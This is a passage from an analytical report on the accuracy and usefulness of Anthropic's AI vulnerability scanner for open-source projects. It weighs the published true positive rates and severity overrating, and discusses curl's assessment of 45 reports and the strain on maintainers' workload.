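Most of this filtering is automatic, but a person has to approve each step and look at each report before it reaches a maintainer. The tool is free, but whoever runs it has to supply the reviewer and pay for access to Claude, the model family that OSS Scanner also uses. The tool's developer reports a fair number of fixed vulnerabilities but no survival rate, so nobody can compare its filtering with MDASH's. When the developer ran a couple of AI scanners on curl in May, most of the findings fell outside what curl's policy counts as a vulnerability, which hints at how much a threat model can remove.

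Filtering this heavily can remove real vulnerabilities, a risk the critics tend to overlook. The MDASH researchers can't have examined thousands of findings closely in 12 days, so earlier steps must have discarded most of them, and some of those were probably real. Scrutineer will also miss a flaw if the model fails to identify how an attacker could reach it. Maintainers who asked Anthropic for everything presumably did so because they would rather discard bad findings themselves than never hear of a good one.

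Anthropic could have a reviewer spend a day or two on each enrolled project's bundle, merging duplicates and marking the findings that look serious. The maintainers would still receive the rest, clearly labelled as unchecked. They would still judge the findings against the threat model, which they know best, but would have much less sorting to do.

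## What the accuracy figures measure

How much checking Anthropic leaves to maintainers depends on how many of its reports are wrong. The company's own figures for the share that are correct range from 62% to 99%. These figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different findings and are based on different definitions of "correct".

Most of the accuracy figures measure only whether the reported bug exists. A report of a real bug can still be flawed in other ways. The maintainers may already know about the bug, it may be harmless under the project's threat model, or the model may have rated its severity too high.

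| Findings | Who judged them | What counted as correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 high and critical findings from an early OSS Scanner | Anthropic's usual testers | Real bug, duplicates included | 99% |
| The same 97 | The same testers | Met Anthropic's disclosure criteria | 88% |
| 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, to 22 May 2026 | Outside firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | Real bug | 90.6% |
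| The same 1,752 | The same reviewers | Real bug of high or critical severity | 62.4% |
| 6,376 findings of any severity, to 2 November 2026 | Outside firms | Real bug, including duplicates and bugs the project is unlikely to fix | 94.2% |
| 74 reports to wolfSSL | wolfSSL | Valid report | 97% |

The May and November figures describe Anthropic's wider disclosure programme, not OSS Scanner.

### The test of 97 findings

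Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking software, checked the 97 findings from 48 projects before the launch. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for coordinated disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

Of the scanner's 97 reports, 96 (99%) described real bugs, and 85 (88%) would have given maintainers something new to act on. Maintainers will probably care more about the lower figure, since they have to compare a duplicate with the earlier report before they can close it. Anthropic could spare them some of this work by merging duplicates among its own findings, which requires no knowledge of the project. Spotting a flaw that the maintainers already know about is harder because it may require access to their private reports.

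One error in 97 findings is too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If the testers had rejected one more finding, the estimate would have doubled. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.6%, so the true rate could be anywhere from one false alarm in several thousand reports to one in 18. Even at one in 18, a bundle of 45 such reports would contain only about two or three false alarms, which most projects could cope with. The 88% figure is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly 80% to 93%.

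Both intervals are valid only if the 97 were a random sample and the errors were independent. Independence is doubtful, because a scanner that gets something wrong about a project in one report may well repeat the mistake in the next.

The result looks better than Anthropic's earlier record. Anthropic's May update reported that reviewers had rejected 9.4% of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. At that rate, a sample of 97 would contain about nine invalid findings, and the chance of finding one or none would be under one in a thousand, so luck is a poor explanation. Stronger models and the agents that cross-check findings may have removed most of the false alarms, though these 97 may also have been easier cases.

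None of the three published categories covers a real bug that the scanner rated too high. This was common in May, when 493 of the 1,587 findings that reviewers confirmed turned out to be below high severity. The testers also decided what was worth disclosing, and the maintainers might have disagreed.

### What wolfSSL and other maintainers found

wolfSSL, the cryptography library in which Mythos Preview found the certificate flaw, judged all but two of 74 reports valid. That is 97%, close to the testers' result, and it comes from people who know the code and have to fix it.

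Only five CVEs came out of the 74 reports, though. The other valid reports may also have described harmful bugs, since projects often fix a vulnerability without publishing an advisory, one CVE can cover several reports, and some CVEs may still be on the way. But wolfSSL publishes CVEs fairly readily. Anthropic's dashboard lists 13 for the library, which may include some of these five, and some of the 13 are for low-severity flaws. So many of the valid reports probably described bugs that wolfSSL didn't consider worth an advisory.

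Some other maintainers complained that the reports inflated severity or misread their threat models. A project can make both complaints about a report it still counts as valid, so maintainers can be very dissatisfied even when a high share of reports are valid.

### The dashboard's true positive rate

The dashboard's true positive rate rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% on 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). For the overall rate to rise that much, the firms must have confirmed about 96% of the findings they reviewed in between.

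Anthropic's "true positive rate" is the share of detections that are real, which statisticians call precision. The name is a little confusing because in statistics a true positive rate is normally the share of real cases that a test detects. Anthropic's figure can't be used to work out how many vulnerabilities the models miss.

Anthropic relies on the firms' verdicts because maintainers' verdicts arrive much later. The rate is a fair measure of whether the models find real bugs, but a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities they find. The dashboard nevertheless describes the confirmed findings as real vulnerabilities. The rate counts a bug outside the project's threat model as a success, even though the project wouldn't call it a vulnerability. It also counts flaws that somebody has already dealt with. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies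 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic calls the number of true positives only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to appear.

VulnCheck finds it odd that the rate has risen while Anthropic has marked more findings as duplicates or withdrawn than as fixed. The rate's definition explains most of this. Duplicates are real bugs, so marking them doesn't lower the rate, and a bug is real whether or not anyone has fixed it.

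Withdrawn findings are a better reason for suspicion, because some of them may have been wrong. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the finding duplicates a known issue or an edit to the details produces a new hash. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawals by November. Even if all of them were false alarms that the firms had wrongly confirmed and Anthropic still counted as valid, the rate would fall only to about 88%.

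### Severity ratings

The true positive rate also leaves out severity. For 1,868 findings, the dashboard compares Claude's original severity rating with an outside firm's. The two ratings match on 88.0% of findings and are at most one level apart on 97.9%. Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firm did and 56 lower. Its critical ratings were the least reliable, as the firms agreed with only 170 of 302.

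These figures probably overstate Claude's accuracy. The comparison includes only 57 findings that Claude rated high or critical and the firm rated medium or low, but reviewers had found 493 such cases by May, so most of those must be missing. The comparison covers only findings on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists what the company has reported or plans to report, and a bug that turns out to be minor is presumably less likely to be listed.

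Maintainers' ratings are lower still. Garrity found that, of the findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated by early September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The gap across all findings may be wider, because a maintainer's rating typically comes from a published advisory, and projects have little reason to publish one for a bug they consider harmless.

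Mythos rated a flaw in MinIO, a data storage system, as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and MinIO rated it medium, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. To use the flaw, an attacker must already hold a powerful administrative token for the system, and even then can only read data. The article examined 27 findings and found mismatched ratings for 14. Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 of those.

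Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers often apply rules of their own that Claude cannot see while it works. Garrity suspects that the model judges generically and would do better with an expert's instructions. If either is right, OSS Scanner could do better than the dashboard's figures, because projects can tell it how they rate severity. No published test shows how much this helps.

### Whether the rate applies to unreviewed reports

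Anthropic expects a true positive rate of over 90% for OSS Scanner. This is a little more cautious than the dashboard's 94.2%, and Anthropic is right not to assume that rate will also apply to OSS Scanner.

The main problem is that the firms review the most serious findings first. Claude rated 77% of the 1,868 findings in the severity comparison high or critical and only 34 low. The ledger suggests that the firms have seen very few low-rated findings, though it is an imperfect record of what they review. Almost all the findings in curl's bundle were low-rated. Low-rated findings may be just as real as critical ones, but they seem more likely to be bugs that no attacker could use, and the true positive rate doesn't count those as errors.

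Other differences favour OSS Scanner. The dashboard combines results from several Claude models over a year, including some weaker than those the service uses. Enrolled projects can describe their threat models in advance, and agents cross-check the findings before the service sends them.

An expected rate of over 90% seems reasonable as the share of reported bugs that exist. The 97-finding test supports it for serious findings, and Stenberg reports that most of curl's 45 findings were real bugs, though few were vulnerabilities. The figure would be far too optimistic as a forecast of how many reports maintainers will accept as vulnerabilities.

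The same percentage also means something different to maintainers. On the reviewed route, the firms' rejections never reach them, so a 94.2% rate doesn't mean one in 17 of the reports they receive is a false alarm. On the unreviewed route, maintainers receive any false alarms the agents miss. A rate just over 90% would allow up to four false alarms in a bundle of 45 reports.

### The November correction

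The dashboard's count of unreviewed reports was also unreliable. On 2 October it showed 4,824 findings that Anthropic had sent directly to maintainers, but on 2 November it showed 3,225. When Anthropic corrected the count, it removed duplicates of its own findings and some findings it had withdrawn.

The drop of 1,599 is a net change, so if Anthropic added new direct reports to the count during October, it removed more than 1,599 old ones. Anthropic didn't say exactly how many were duplicates. The nearest substitute is VulnCheck's count of the public ledger, in which duplicates rose from two on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November (VulnCheck's text also gives the later number as 1,654). Withdrawals rose from 245 to 419. The ledger includes findings that went through outside review or that Anthropic hadn't yet reported, so these numbers don't show how many of the removed direct reports were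 duplicates.

VulnCheck takes the increase as evidence that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic delayed acting on them. Anthropic's glossary suggests instead that the models had found the same bugs more than once and Anthropic had failed to notice. An entry marked as a duplicate on the ledger is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, and Anthropic records already known flaws differently.

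The duplicates therefore resulted from poor sorting rather than delay, and Anthropic could have caught them without help from maintainers. If Anthropic sent each removed finding as a separate report, about a third of the October count was duplicates and reports it later withdrew. Only 11% of the findings in the 97-finding test were duplicates, but that test covered about two findings per project. Duplicates are probably more common when a project receives everything the models have found.

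The correction is weaker evidence about OSS Scanner itself. The October count of 4,824 dates from six days before the launch, so it mostly reflects earlier direct reports, including those maintainers had requested. The November count may include some of the service's own reports. Anthropic may also have improved its handling of duplicates since finding the problem.

### The missing independent audit

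There has been no independent audit. Most of the accuracy figures come from people Anthropic engaged, and Garrity and Help Net Security had to work largely from findings that Anthropic had chosen to make public. The firms have reputations to protect and rejected 367 findings, so there is no particular reason to think they accept findings too readily, but outsiders can't check most of their verdicts while the details remain secret.

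A useful audit would take a random sample of the reports the service has sent, at every severity, and ask maintainers and outside testers whether each one describes a new vulnerability. It could also run the scanner on code in which maintainers have already fixed the known flaws. According to Schneier on Security, independent researchers working with similar models found that AI that detects nearly every real bug also reports plausible vulnerabilities in correct, patched code. This test would show whether the scanner does the same, which Anthropic's published figures can't.

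## What curl found in its 45 reports

curl's maintainers have done part of what an independent audit would do. They judged every claimed vulnerability in their first bundle from OSS Scanner, and they did it in a public issue tracker, where anyone can read the reports and dispute the verdicts. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, published the results on 18 November 2026. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified real problems, but only five of those were vulnerabilities.

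### Why curl signed up

People can run curl from the command line, but most who depend on it never do, and instead use other software that contains its library, libcurl. AISLE (2026), a security company that searches curl for flaws with its own AI tools, says curl is on more than 30 billion devices, including cars and household appliances.

Stenberg had reason to be skeptical of Anthropic's scanner. In May, a Mythos scan of curl found one low-severity vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* quotes his conclusion that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

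A later report from Anthropic impressed Stenberg much more. It described a flaw in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2. curl could keep using memory after releasing it, and an attacker who controlled what went into that memory next might be able to run their own code. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) called the flaw one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time and described the report and its reproducer as "awesome". The maintainers rated the flaw high and released the fix on 14 October, a few weeks before their next planned release.

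Stenberg (2026) explains in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, one of his weekly emails, that this report persuaded him OSS Scanner might be useful. The 45 reports arrived on 5 November, and the scanner had rated all but one of them low.

### The verdicts

curl has a simple procedure for judging such reports, which Stenberg (2026) sets out in *Scrutinize our assessments*. A maintainer first tags a report as awaiting assessment. Once the maintainers have considered it, they replace that tag with a severity level or with "none", which means that they will treat the problem as an ordinary bug. They will reconsider if somebody offers a convincing argument.

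| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The maintainers lowered the scanner's one medium finding to low. Of the 44 findings it had rated low, they accepted four as vulnerabilities.

Only one of the 45 reports was completely wrong. It described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and a maintainer who applied its proposed patch unread would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A reproducer doesn't protect against this kind of mistake, because it shows what a program does, not what it should do. The agents that cross-check findings didn't catch the error either.

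VulnCheck published an interim count on 9 November, when 34 of the reports were public. By then the maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities and rejected 19, with nine still undecided. They accepted five in the end, so they probably changed their minds about at least one, although Stenberg doesn't mention it. Anthropic's true positive rate counts real bugs, and most of the rejected reports described real bugs, so the rejections don't put the rate in question, contrary to what VulnCheck argued. Anthropic expected a rate above 90% for OSS Scanner, and at curl it was 91%.

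### Why so few of the bugs were vulnerabilities

libcurl has a very large number of options, which programmers can combine in almost endless ways. AI models keep trying combinations until something unexpected happens. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), written two weeks before the bundle arrived, Stenberg complains about two kinds of report that result from this. In one, the model has found a sequence of steps that no real application is ever likely to use. In the other, the problem occurs every time, so a programmer who wrote such an application would notice it at once. In both cases the code does something wrong, and in neither is a user likely to come to harm.

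He similarly says that people usually report a bug because curl did something they didn't expect, whereas the bugs the OSS Scanner found are mostly "theoretical" ones that no user had run into.

It is a matter of judgement when a problem becomes too unlikely to count as a vulnerability. curl's disclosure policy defines a low-severity vulnerability as one that is "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger". A model that read this definition could reasonably rate a far-fetched flaw as low. The maintainers now rank many such flaws below low and treat them as ordinary bugs.

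This change is recent, and it makes the 11% hard to interpret. curl's maintainers have gradually been getting stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and in October Stenberg wrote that he personally intended to turn down more reports of flaws that hurt nobody. OSS Scanner's bundle arrived while the standard was changing. The maintainers can't dismiss low-severity flaws altogether, because if curl refuses a CVE number to a true vulnerability, someone can appeal and another organisation will assign one.

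Stenberg writes that the 11% share of vulnerabilities is below the average for vulnerability reports to curl in 2026, and that the 80% share of ordinary bugs is far above the roughly 43% from earlier in the year. Both comparisons are partly unfair to the scanner, because the maintainers judged most of the earlier reports by an older, looser standard. If that standard had counted, for example, nine of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, the share of vulnerabilities would have been 31%. Nobody has checked, so the size of the effect is unknown.

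Reports from other people in the same weeks make a fairer comparison, but there are few of them. The following week curl received eight new reports from elsewhere and confirmed none, according to Stenberg (2026) in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. If each had had the same 11% chance of success as the scanner's reports, all eight would still have failed about 39% of the time, so this doesn't show that the scanner did better. Curl had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release on 24 October, as Stenberg (2026) records in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, and 18 on 14 November. That increase equals the scanner's five, so everyone else seems to have added few or none in those three weeks.

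The stricter bar reclassifies some vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs, but it doesn't change whether a report describes a real bug, so the 91% share of real bugs is the more reliable of the two figures. It also compares well with what curl usually gets. Stenberg says only that vulnerabilities averaged more than 11% of earlier reports. If we guess 20%, and ordinary bugs were 43%, the other 37% described no bug, compared with 9% of the scanner's reports. The scanner would have a lower share of false reports at any plausible vulnerability rate.

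He says the reports "have high quality, but are way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He adds that readers should keep the stricter standard in mind.

### What the wrong label costs

When the scanner calls a bug a vulnerability, it creates extra work for curl's maintainers, even though their policy is to fix all known bugs. They need to assess the claim promptly because it might be serious. If they confirm it, the vulnerability needs a CVE number and an advisory, and they also copy the fix into older versions of curl that they still support.

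AISLE has delivered the same kind of finding more gently. In September it sent curl 160 problems its tools had found while looking for vulnerabilities, and it made clear that none of them was a vulnerability. Many came with patches. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026* describes the maintainers fixing whichever ones they wanted, with no deadline. The 160 findings seem to have caused much less strain than OSS Scanner's 45.

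OSS Scanner could have done something similar, as it already has a category for ordinary bugs. If it had put the 36 there, curl would have received nine claimed vulnerabilities, five of them correct, and 59 ordinary bugs that could wait. The maintainers left the 23 bugs the scanner had labelled ordinary alone while they worked on the rest, and hadn't analysed them by 18 November.

If the scanner labelled findings more cautiously, it could mark a real vulnerability as an ordinary bug, and the maintainers might not look at it for months, leaving it open. That risk seems worth taking for a project that receives almost nothing above low severity. Projects can tell the scanner how they rate severity, though Stenberg doesn't mention curl having done so. It would be easy for curl to try telling it to label findings that depend on improbable combinations of options as ordinary bugs.

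### Handling the bundle

curl asks people not to send vulnerability reports by email, because the maintainers lose track of them, and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. OSS Scanner's bundle was an email with 45 long AI-generated explanations attached. The maintainers had of course asked for it, but it still didn't fit the way they work. Stenberg had to turn the archive into separate entries in the issue tracker, which took "a little scripting and lots of manual fiddling".

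The length of the reports was one of his main irritations. He writes that they were always very long, however simple the problem, and that reports from people are still much better in this respect. Every maintainer who assesses a finding has to read through the padding, so the extra reading time adds up over 45 reports. Excessive length is also one of the easier faults for Anthropic to correct.

Some of the patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through the report and then write the fix. Stenberg doesn't say how many patches fell into each group.

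Even so, the maintainers worked through the reports quickly. By 14 November, nine days after the email, they had confirmed the five vulnerabilities and judged almost all the other reports to be ordinary bugs. By 18 November, 11 of the bugs were still open, so the project had dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems in under two weeks. Stenberg writes that they "worked fiercely" to reach the first verdicts while reports from other people kept arriving, but he doesn't say how many hours the work took.

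Outside volunteers fixed some of the bugs. Since late October, curl has handled minor vulnerabilities in public, so newcomers can see them and offer patches, and Stenberg reports that a fair number of volunteers take on AI-found bugs this way. Reclassifying a rejected vulnerability as a normal bug is also easy when it is already in the public tracker. A project without as many volunteers would probably have had many more than 11 bugs left.

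### How this fits with Anthropic's test

In Anthropic's test, 85 of 97 findings were worth disclosing, whereas only five of curl's 45 reports described real vulnerabilities. Both results can be right, because the scanner had rated all 97 test findings high or critical but gave neither rating to any of curl's 45. Together, they show that the scanner is usually right about the vulnerabilities it rates as serious and usually wrong about the minor ones it reports, at least by the standards of a strict project.

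The HTTP/2 flaw supports this reading. Anthropic's models found it in curl, and the maintainers agreed it was serious. But Anthropic reported it before OSS Scanner launched, so it isn't evidence about the service itself.

Four of curl's 45 reports described bugs that did not exist, compared with one of the 97 findings. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. The scanner may make more mistakes about minor problems, or curl's maintainers may notice mistakes that testers who know the code less well would miss.

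The bundle unsurprisingly contained nothing serious. Before October, curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*), and the maintainers had just fixed the third. Another high-severity report weeks later would have been either a lucky find or an exaggerated rating.

### How far curl's experience applies to other projects

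curl is an unusual project to judge the scanner by. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg writes that few other projects have had as much scrutiny in recent years. The AISLE audit was the fifth official one by outsiders, and AISLE's engineers alone account for 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year. With so many people and models having already searched the code, whatever remains is likely to be obscure. A project that nobody has examined so closely would probably get more serious findings, and a larger share of its reports might be vulnerabilities.

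However, trivial findings don't prove that curl has no worse vulnerabilities left. People used the same argument to excuse Mythos in May, when its scan found one vulnerability in curl. AISLE says that Stenberg's post about that scan set off a wave of research, which led to a release with fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, a record at the time. The October release then fixed 22. It is unlikely that nearly all of these were in code written after May, so the scan probably missed many of them.

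Curl's maintainers are also unusually experienced at assessing reports and have a written policy on severity, so they may reject more reports than other projects would. A project with less practice might accept the scanner's labels and publish dozens of advisories for harmless bugs. It would then have a higher share of confirmed vulnerabilities than curl, but its users would be worse off. Anyone comparing results between projects will need to know how each one decides what counts as a vulnerability.

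### Whether curl will stay

Stenberg accepts that fixing a problem nobody has encountered prevents people from encountering it later. The five confirmed vulnerabilities are also a real contribution, since they presumably make up about a quarter of the 19 that curl plans to publish with its release on 9 December. But he may still reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

The second bundle came about a month after the first. It has 25 findings, all of which the scanner rated low, as Stenberg (2026) reports in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*. The maintainers were preparing the release, so they put off all 25 until afterwards. If they confirm these at the same rate as the low-rated findings in the first bundle, about two will be vulnerabilities. Stenberg hasn't said whether that would be enough to keep curl enrolled.

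## The effect on maintainers' workload

OSS Scanner's reports reached curl when its maintainers already had more reports than they could comfortably handle. Most of the reports already waiting came from other people running AI models on curl's code, and the same few maintainers had to handle them too. How much a bundle of reports burdens a project therefore depends partly on what other work is waiting.

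### From bad reports to too many good ones

In 2025, curl's problem was false reports. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on Stenberg's blog, they were exhausting the team, and bad reports written by people were also increasing. curl closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 and stopped using HackerOne, the website through which it had received reports. It returned to HackerOne in March because it had found GitHub inadequate for handling reports. After that, almost all reports involved AI, but bad ones were no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on the same blog.

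The better reports were harder to judge. Stenberg (2026) describes in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* how he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then changed his mind and decided it was just a bug.

By the summer, curl was getting twice as many reports as in 2025 and had seven maintainers to handle them, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026). The project announced that it would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August so that the maintainers could rest. But on 20 October, Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that he expected no let-up for several months. That week, curl received about ten new reports a day, and Stenberg spent most of his time sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them.

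At ten reports a day, OSS Scanner's 45 reports equalled four or five days of ordinary inflow. But the inflow varies a lot. In the week to 21 November, curl received only eight reports from other sources, and at that rate 45 reports would take more than five weeks to arrive. A batch of that size can be a modest addition to a project's security work or most of that work for a month, and maintainers don't choose when it arrives.

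curl has plenty of company. Stenberg's October slides name 28 projects in a section on overload, among them Git, Python, the Linux kernel and wolfSSL. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that some projects were getting hundreds of reports at one time.

### Why maintainers can't ignore the reports

People who dislike AI often tell Stenberg to ignore the reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that the reports are typically accurate, and that a real vulnerability endangers curl's users whether a person or an AI found it. He adds that some of curl's developers sell support for it under contracts that partly oblige them to provide secure releases. Those customers came because of curl's record, which the project would lose if it stopped fixing flaws.

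The argument about users still applies to a volunteer with no customers, though the one about contracts doesn't. Refusing reports made with AI wouldn't work either. Stenberg says AI had some part in every one of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in the previous few months, so curl would have had to refuse them all.

### How many reports lead to fixes

By May, maintainers were asking Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. This was before OSS Scanner, so at least some of them were presumably struggling with reviewed reports. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that Anthropic had by then disclosed 530 high- and critical-severity flaws and that maintainers had patched 75 of them.

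The totals were much larger by 2 November. These cover Anthropic's whole disclosure programme, across 680 projects, and all severities:

| Stage | Findings | Share of those reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 100% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 629 | 12% |
| Marked "fixed" in the public ledger | 217 | 4% |

"Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer has responded, possibly to say the report was wrong. At least 3,006 findings had a response but no patch that Anthropic knew of. Maintainers have therefore answered most of the reports and then rejected them, put them off or not finished the work. The dashboard doesn't show how many fall into each group.

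VulnCheck used the lowest of these figures in its critical review of 9 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries. After excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, VulnCheck counted 217 fixed, 4,866 reported and 193 not yet reported. The article calls all of these validated vulnerabilities, which can't be right, because Anthropic sent many of them without outside review.

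It also gives the 4,866 as almost 13% of the remaining entries, but they are about 92% of those entries and 13% of all 37,966 candidates. The mistake suggests that Anthropic still holds most of the findings in its ledger, when it has sent nearly all of them.

The gap between 217 and 629 comes from two ways of counting. Cornelißen explains that maintainers have released fixes for 629 findings, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, but that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The other 412 must therefore be among the findings that VulnCheck counts as only reported. VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low, since projects usually publish a CVE along with a fix. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review by advertising its products, which may explain the review's tone.

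The trend VulnCheck draws from the ledger is also unreliable. VulnCheck counted only 15 more fixes since its September review, alongside 4,613 new entries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) dates the earlier snapshot to 26 August, so the 15 fixes cover nearly ten weeks. But VulnCheck says Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, and the ledger omits 412 patches, so it is a poor measure of how fast maintainers are working. The dashboard's count of 629 patches is the better figure, though 12% is still a low share.

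Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May, which SecurityWeek's *Anthropic: Mythos Detected 23,000 Potential Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* quotes:

- Most reports were still well within the 90 days that Anthropic's policy allowed for a fix.
- Some projects patch a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for the patch itself and probably misses some.
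- Maintainers were already overloaded, and Anthropic's reports were adding to the load even at a "relatively slow pace".

Time is a weaker explanation for the gap now, since anything reported in May is long past 90 days. It may still explain much of the gap, because the ledger more than doubled between late August and November, though Anthropic may have sent some of those reports before listing them. Missed patches probably account for part of it too. The overload has got worse since May, and Anthropic has meanwhile launched a service that can deliver 45 reports in one email. In its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic says it aims to pace its reports to what maintainers can absorb. With OSS Scanner, it leaves maintainers to judge how much they can absorb when they sign up.

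### The cost of each useful result

curl's maintainers assessed 45 reports to get five confirmed vulnerabilities, or nine reports for each. wolfSSL received 74 reports that led to five CVEs, or about 15 for each. There are two rough estimates of the time a report takes. The ImageMagick maintainer's half an hour to an hour covers only reading and understanding it, while Robinson spoke of two to eight hours for each report.

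| | Reports per result | At 0.5–1 hour per report | At 2–8 hours per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, per confirmed vulnerability | 9 | 4.5–9 hours | 18–72 hours |
| wolfSSL, per CVE | about 15 | 7–15 hours | 30–118 hours |

Neither project has published its actual hours, so the table shows only the likely scale. The hours per vulnerability at wolfSSL may be lower, since not every vulnerability gets a CVE.

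Nine reports per vulnerability is a much better ratio than curl's in 2025, when the project received more than 20 reports for each legitimate one. It is worse than the ratio from the Mythos scan in May, which produced five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. According to Cornelißen, the curl project needed hours of checking to establish that only one was real.

Maintainers read far fewer reports for each useful one if ordinary bugs count as useful. Of curl's 45 reports, 41 described real problems, so its maintainers read about 1.1 reports per real problem. That makes the reports worthwhile for a project that wants to hear about every defect, but one with time only for vulnerabilities has to read eight other reports for each vulnerability it finds.

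### What prior review would have saved

If one of Anthropic's outside firms had checked curl's bundle before Anthropic sent it, a perfect review would have removed the four reports that described no bug. The maintainers would still have read 41 reports, about eight for each vulnerability. At wolfSSL, only two of the 74 reports were invalid, so removing them would hardly have changed the number of reports per vulnerability.

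The 36 ordinary bugs would probably have passed review, because Anthropic's reviewers count any real bug as valid. The reviewers might have lowered the severity ratings, but the scanner had already given nearly all of these bugs the lowest one. Leaving them in the queue would have saved curl more work, but only until Anthropic or somebody else reported them.

Review would save maintainers more work when a bundle contains many duplicates. Outsiders can now spot many duplicates at curl because its minor reports are public, so Anthropic could check its findings against those reports before sending its own.

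Cornelißen offers some evidence that maintainers fix more of the reported flaws when reports are checked first. He runs KIberschutz, a small vulnerability-finding project that double-checks each finding and attaches proof before contacting a maintainer. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of those findings, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference, since KIberschutz averages eight and Anthropic about 7.5, although some projects received very large bundles from Anthropic. But the KIberschutz figures are Cornelißen's own, and he doesn't say how serious the flaws were or how long maintainers had to fix them.

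Anthropic's totals show that reviewing findings is not enough to get them patched. By 2 November, the company had sent maintainers 1,862 reviewed findings, and maintainers had patched 629 findings in total, reviewed and unreviewed. Even if all 629 had been reviewed, about two thirds of the reviewed findings would still have been unpatched. The true share is probably higher, because some of the patches must have been for unreviewed reports. Separate patch rates for reviewed and unreviewed reports would make the effect of review much clearer.

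### Checking and fixing

Outsiders can do some of the checking, which can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a big business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Triaging them would take an estimated $128,000 of an engineer's time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. The estimate assumes half an hour per finding, and a good filter would discard many much faster.

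Once maintainers have confirmed a vulnerability, they have to:

- design a fix that doesn't break other software
- test it and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code
- work out which versions have the flaw
- write an advisory and publish a release

A reviewer who only checks reports doesn't save maintainers the work of fixing the problems. At curl, where fixes are usually quick, checking reports seems to be more work than fixing the problems, though a bundle with 41 real problems still required a lot of fixing.

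Fixing vulnerabilities also creates more reports. Stenberg writes that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Each accurate report can therefore lead to several more, and reviewing reports before sending them doesn't prevent this.

### What Anthropic provides to help

The reproducers help most with checking reports, but they don't help maintainers decide whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg says producing one used to be a very complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". Maintainers can also rerun the reproducer after writing a fix to see whether the problem is gone.

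Proposed patches are meant to make bugs easier to fix, but Stenberg's team usually had to write the fix anyway. Even a good patch needs careful review, and curl is already short of reviewers. The project recently limited each contributor to two open pull requests after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes of uneven quality, some from people who didn't seem to understand what they had submitted. The scanner's search for the change that introduced a bug may save time more reliably. Stenberg has asked outsiders to help find exactly when flaws appeared, and maintainers can check the answer fairly easily.

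Anthropic also provides financial support, mostly as credits for using its models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations and a new $35 million fund of Claude credits for groups that help maintainers. Grants from the fund will support work such as patching vulnerabilities in widely used projects. Groups can use the credits to have a model draft patches or sort reports, but not to pay the people who have to read the results.

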